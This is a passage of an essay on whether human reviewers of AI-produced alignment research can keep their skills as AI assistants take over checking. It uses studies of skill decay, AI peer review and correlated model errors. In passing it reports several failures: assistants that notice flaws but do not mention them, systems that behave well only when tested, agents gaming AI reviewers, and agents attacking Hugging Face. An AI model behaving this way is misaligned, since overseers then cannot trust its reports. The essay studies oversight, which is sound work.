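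Giving reviewers an AI's evidence without its verdict may avoid some of this. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI system check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When they also saw the evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on it too much.

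As the participants gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more opinionated kinds of help made them less accurate. This supports the idea that an assistant can replace lost skill, because the people with the least practice seem to have benefited most. But a web search could settle whether many of these sentences were true, and it can seldom do that for a research result.

Dividing the work by the AI's confidence has another weakness. The AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were in the 280 sentences that people checked. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI was confident, which no person would have checked.

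### AI as a peer reviewer

Peer review is closer to what alignment reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One credited an AI reviewer with a major objection that no human reviewer had raised. Another thought the AI reviews were more thorough than the human ones and very good on technical matters, but that the human reviews contained points "that can only come from years of experience".

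The organisers of AAAI 2026, an AI conference, provided AI reviews alongside human ones and surveyed people's opinions of them. Baumann, Pei and colleagues report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate small problems and to contain technical errors themselves. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, the agents' AI reviewer similarly listed fatal problems among many minor ones. In all these cases, experienced people were most useful for deciding which objections mattered, which is hard to learn from a list of objections.

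### Why an assistant may miss the same flaws

Agents will probably check their own work before a human sees it. If the assistant is a copy of the agent, or was trained in much the same way, it will tend to be bad at finding the flaws that remain. Suppose the assistant that caught 80% of flaws in a test catches only 20% of those that survive the agent's own checks. With its help, a practised reviewer would then miss 4.8 of 20 flawed results a month, and an out-of-practice reviewer would miss 8. Lost skill would let through an extra 3.2 a month, almost as many as with no assistant.

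Bowkis and colleagues worry about this because agents share weights, data and training. Using a different model as the assistant would help, but perhaps less each year. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for how often accurate models agree because both are right. Harder questions did not explain the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the models' internal design might not be enough to reverse it.

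Baumann and colleagues looked for the same problem in reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software had classed 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. AI-generated reviews of different papers resembled one another slightly more than other reviews did, and the effect was much larger when the researchers had AI reviewers assess 60 of the papers. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For an accepted paper and a rejected one chosen at random, average human scores ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, while average AI scores did so about 71% of the time.

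These findings are limited evidence of shared blind spots. Two accurate reviewers would also agree, and two similarly worded reviews don't necessarily miss the same flaw. Human scores had an unfair advantage in predicting acceptance, because the people who made the acceptance decisions had read the reviews. Still, the second and third AI reviews of a paper probably add less than independent reviews would, so a laboratory that counted them as independent would be overconfident.

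Discussion among copies of a model may make matters worse. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate, after instructing some to hold a true belief and others a false one. A copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, minority members who were right gave way 11.1% of the time, and those who were wrong corrected themselves 27.8% of the time. Mixing models therefore seems worthwhile, even if their mistakes are becoming more alike.

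An assistant can also make human reviewers' judgments more alike. In a small feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The study covered only one paper, so the difference could easily be luck. If the effect is real, the laboratory would lose low scores like the 3, which may come from the only reviewer to notice a serious flaw.

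Agents could also learn to exploit a weakness that all copies of an assistant share. Baumann and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite papers in response to an AI review, without improving the science, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Agents trained to satisfy an AI reviewer might learn to do the same, even if nobody intended it.

### Who checks the assistant?

A reviewer who can't judge a result unaided has to decide whether to believe the assistant. But deciding whether an AI system is trustworthy is itself alignment research, so the reviewer still has a hard judgement to make. A second assistant could check the first, but then someone would have to judge the second. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and quotes Carlsmith's view that developers would need "substantive amounts of alignment" before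 they could safely use AI for this work.

The chain of checks could end if each check were easier than the one before. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems from China's university entrance exam. A small model answered 46.1% of them correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53.1%, and people who reviewed critiques of its answers reached 56.3%. The gains were modest, and the test used a weak model and problems with definite answers.

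A laboratory could instead let an older, more trusted AI system judge debates between newer ones. Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges do not support relying on this. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

A more practical answer to the regress is to measure how often an assistant is right, which doesn't require understanding how it works. McAleese and colleagues knew which bugs they had planted, so they could count how many CriticGPT caught. If an assistant catches all of 100 planted flaws, a laboratory can be 95% confident that the assistant misses less than about 3% of similar flaws. The laboratory can repeat the test with each new assistant, and include sound results to measure false alarms.

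McAleese and colleagues warn that planted bugs differ from the ones language models naturally produce. Nobody can knowingly plant a flaw that no expert would recognise. Where experts agree on a wrong answer, the answer key will contain their mistake, and an assistant will score better by repeating it. There is also no answer key for whether a much more capable model is safe to deploy. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for deciding whether a model can be trusted to do safety research independently.

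An assistant may also fail to mention a problem that it can recognise. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could tell an answer was flawed without pointing out the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 noticed glaring problems it had not flagged, and that it identified them immediately when asked. An assistant's measured detection rate would therefore depend partly on who was asking. An assistant that could tell a test from real work might also perform well only in the test.

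People also have to create the tests. McAleese and colleagues' contractors had to invent each bug, explain it, and check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. An alignment laboratory would need people who could do the same with experiments, for example by undertraining a comparison model slightly, so that the result still looked plausible. Reviewers who could no longer notice this kind of flaw would struggle to plant one.

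## Can reviewers' skill be kept up until the handover, and at what cost?

How much practice reviewers need depends first on how long their skill must last. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, less than a year and a half away. Fortune (2026) says this system could set its own research questions. But OpenAI says it would work "under human supervision", so people would still have to judge its results after that date, and a handover would come later.

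Forecasters expect a much longer wait for a related milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) expected most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, on the same condition that it happens before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

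These dates are compatible with OpenAI's because the panel was forecasting a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI system could take over alignment research without being a good lawyer or accountant. The panel may also be too cautious. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success, and METR reported a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

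If the handover comes within about two years, the main danger is that current reviewers lose skill quickly. If it takes until 2050, a researcher who was 35 in 2026 will be 59, and most reviewers will be people who have not yet joined the field. The supply of newcomers does not look promising, since the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expects people with up to a year's experience to remain a small share of new hires at the top technology companies.

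### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who learned a skill and then stopped using it. After more than a year, people scored on average about 1.3 standard deviations lower than just after training, which would put the average person below about 90% of those who had just finished training. Mental skills declined more than physical ones (1.15 standard deviations against 0.75, over all lengths of time), and accuracy declined more than speed (1.00 against 0.32). Both comparisons are bad news for reviewers, who need to be accurate at a mental task.

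However, the review is a poor guide to how fast a reviewer's skill would decline. The figure for more than a year rests on only three results, and the losses do not grow steadily with time. The losses were 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.03 after six months to a year. The studies in each group used different tasks, which probably explains the odd pattern. Most were also laboratory studies, and in some, training ended as soon as people had done the task once without error. An alignment researcher with years of practice should forget more slowly.

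A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), found that people lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without practice. It covered only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation on nearly the same data, also describes cases closer to a reviewer's. Surgical trainees who returned from research posts felt less proficient at complex technical skills, and their supervisors agreed. In another study, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

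Complex skills may last better than these figures suggest. Another review, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found only modest losses on complex tasks and the greatest losses on tasks with moderate mental demands and few physical ones. In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a simulation of naval warfare and brought them back eight weeks later. People whose training had been spread over more days had lost no skill, while those trained over fewer days had lost some.

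### How fast they come back

People often relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 81 students for five hours to handle a simulated oil-rig explosion. Their average individual score fell 39%, from 141 out of 600 at the end of training to 86 when they returned about 73 days later. It then rose to 162 within a two-hour session. The students had clearly kept some of their skill, but they were still beginners, so part of the recovery may have been new learning.

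This partly supports the view of the Anthropic employee who thought fading skills could come back if needed. A laboratory might therefore let its reviewers get out of practice and retrain them just before each overall safety assessment, as armies expect reservists to need only a short refresher when called up. Two weeks of retraining every six months would take about 8% of working time, only slightly less than the 10% needed to practise one day in ten.

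Retraining also comes too late for results that reviewers accepted in the meantime, and agents will already have built on some of them. The students returned to the same simulation, but research methods change. A refresher on methods a reviewer used to know would not correct knowledge that had gone out of date, as Collins's knowledge of physics had.

### What kind of practice?

Aviation has the most experience with asking skilled people to work without automation. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when their workload is low. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) lists minimum amounts of unaided practice and simulator training among the remedies proposed for aviation and medicine. Neither the alert nor these proposals establish how much practice is enough.

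Hand flying alone may not be enough to maintain pilots' skills, since Casner's pilots could still control the aircraft but had trouble keeping track of where they were. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate also fell, even though they still worked without AI on some days. Similarly, a laboratory that made its reviewers write code by hand once a week might preserve little beyond their coding skill. They would also need to practise planning an experiment, predicting its result and working out why the actual result differed from their prediction.

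The 1998 review supports making practice resemble the real task. People lost about twice as much skill when they were tested in conditions different from those of their training, though only four results covered this case. The oil-rig experiment suggests that people should also practise the whole job. Teams that began their return session with each member running the entire rescue alone then scored 35 points below their earlier level, compared with 93 points below for teams that began by working together, with each member in one role. In a laboratory, a reviewer who normally checks only the statistics might benefit from occasionally running a whole experiment.

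Reproducing an agent's results by hand meets most of these conditions, and it also checks the results. Reviewers could record a verdict before reproducing each result, then find out whether they were right. But they would rarely encounter a flaw. Suppose ten reviewers each spend two days a month on this, and each reproduction takes three days. They could reproduce about seven of the laboratory's 200 monthly results. If 10% of results are flawed, each reviewer would encounter a flawed one about every 15 months. For reviewers to see flaws more often, the laboratory would need to plant errors or choose results that somebody already suspects.

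Reviewers could instead rotate between doing research and judging it. Doing research one week in ten takes the same share of their time as one day in ten, and it leaves time to finish an experiment. It also leaves a gap of about nine weeks, roughly as long as the one in the naval simulation. One year in ten would take the same share too, but reviewers could lose a lot of skill in the nine years between.

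Voluntary practice will probably not work, whatever form it takes. In the naval experiment, some participants could watch refresher videos of about ten minutes each during the eight weeks. Arthur and colleagues offered bonuses for the two best scores when participants returned, but only 22 of the 76 people watched any. Those who did were more confident and keener to master the task, with no clear difference in ability. Watching did not reduce the loss of skill, but it did help people with an unfamiliar mission. Short lessons might therefore help reviewers with new kinds of flaw, even if they don't replace practice.

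### Assistants designed to teach

A laboratory would lose less output if people could learn while using AI. Mehra and colleagues at the consulting firm Accenture have built a prototype called SHIELD that runs alongside a coding agent. The agent records why it made each change, what alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD compares this with a record of what the developer already knows, and prompts the developer with a question if something looks new to them. In their example, the coding agent changes how a payment program retries failed messages, making it wait longer after each failure and vary the delay at random. SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the idea, gives a short lesson if the answer is incomplete, and later checks their understanding.

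Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested whether people learn from SHIELD. Its questions stay in a queue until the developer chooses to answer them, so busy people may ignore them, as most participants ignored the naval videos. SHIELD also bases its lessons on the coding agent's own account of its reasoning. If that account is mistaken or misleading, reviewers of alignment research would learn to accept the explanation they are supposed to question.

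Some evidence supports a tool that makes the learner do more of the work. *AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, describes a system in which learners work through a scenario with AI agents that play roles such as mentor. In programming lessons, learners and agents run and revise code in a shared workspace. The team ran two randomised experiments in which every group used the same language model. In legal reasoning, people learned more with the system than with an ordinary chatbot. In programming, people who used the system did better on unseen problems than people taught by the model acting as a conventional teacher.

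These results, like the experiment with hints for mathematics students, suggest that an assistant's design matters even when the underlying model is the same. But the developers were testing their own product, and both comparisons were with other ways of using AI, so they do not show that people learned more than they would have without AI. Learning law or programming is also different from maintaining an expert's ability to find flaws. The simplest design for maintaining that ability may be an assistant that withholds its verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own.

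### What one day in ten would cost

A day without AI costs more as agents become more useful, but there is a limit. If a researcher produces r times as much on an ordinary day as on a day without AI, practising one day in ten loses this share of output:

share lost = 0.1 × (1 − 1/r)

At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. If each agent workday were worth as much as a human one, r would be 4.1 and the laboratory would lose 7.6% of its output. The actual r is probably lower today, because people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If output is proportional to the days people spend working with agents, the loss can't exceed 10%, however productive the agents become.

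The real loss might be smaller, because agents could keep running experiments that someone had started the day before, and others could use the spare computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59.2% within a week in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

The earlier example of a laboratory with 180 sound and 20 flawed results a month shows the benefit of practice. Suppose practice keeps reviewers' detection rate at 70%, when it would otherwise fall to 50%, and reviewers make up a fifth of the research staff. The assistant in the table catches 80% of flaws, independently of the reviewers.

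| Who practises | Assistant? | Sound results lost per month | Flawed results avoided per month | Sound results lost per flawed one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research staff | No | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| All research staff | Yes | 13.6 | 0.9 | 15 |
| Reviewers only | No | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Reviewers only | Yes | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3 |

If only reviewers practise and they have no assistant, the laboratory loses less than one sound result for each flawed one it avoids. This is worthwhile if accepting a flawed result does more harm than losing a sound one. With a good assistant, the laboratory loses about three sound results for each flawed one it avoids, which may still be worthwhile for results that decide whether to deploy a model. The assistant makes practice look less worthwhile on average, but practice is more useful whenever the assistant fails.

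The detection rate is the least certain figure, because nobody has shown that practising one day in ten would keep it at 70%. If practice kept it only at 60%, the loss for reviewers without an assistant would nearly double, to 1.3 sound results. The laboratory would also need about 11% more reviewers to give each result the same attention, because practice would take up a tenth of their time.

### Falling behind a rival

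A laboratory that lost 7.6% of its output would need about 17.3 months to do 16 months' work. Its managers might refuse to fall more than five weeks behind a competitor, particularly if they see no decline in their reviewers' skill. If reviewers were a separate fifth of the staff and only they practised, the delay would be about a week. But at present many researchers judge the work of their own agents, so most of the laboratory may need practice.

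OpenAI has accepted delays for safety before. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. But that pause followed a public incident, and fading skill produces no incident until someone misses a serious flaw. Individual researchers face the same pressure as their employers, because a colleague who skips practice will appear to get more done.

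A rule that applied to every laboratory would remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping reviewers in practice. Requiring laboratories to test their reviewers on planted errors and publish the detection rates would be better than requiring a minimum number of practice days, which managers could fill with easy work. Each laboratory could then find the cheapest way to keep its rate up. The tests would have to include new kinds of error regularly, or reviewers would practise only for the test.

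### A small group that stays in practice

A laboratory could also keep a few people in constant practice and let everyone else's skill decline. This would cost little, and the group could spend far more than one day in ten on research by hand. They could also plant the errors used to test other reviewers and AI assistants.

Such a group could not protect all the results. If two of ten reviewers stayed in practice and took a random fifth of the results, they would miss 1.2 flawed results a month and the other eight reviewers would miss 8. The total would be 9.2, compared with 10 if nobody practised. The group would catch more flaws if it reviewed the most suspicious results, but reviewers who were out of practice would be choosing which ones to send.

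It makes more sense to reserve the practised group for the results that a safety assessment depends on. In the earlier example, an assessment that relied on forty accepted results had about an 88% chance of including at least one flawed result when reviewers had lost their skill. If the practised group had reviewed those forty, the chance would be about 73%. That is still high, so the group would also need time to examine each result more thoroughly than an ordinary reviewer could.

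Members of a small group may come to share the same mistaken assumptions, and a laboratory that relies on five people can't easily replace one who leaves. If one in seven left each year, half of the original group would be gone in about four and a half years. That hardly matters if the handover comes in 2028 or 2029, but if it comes in 2050, the group will have to recruit and train successors several times. The laboratory will then need juniors who have done enough research by hand to be worth recruiting.
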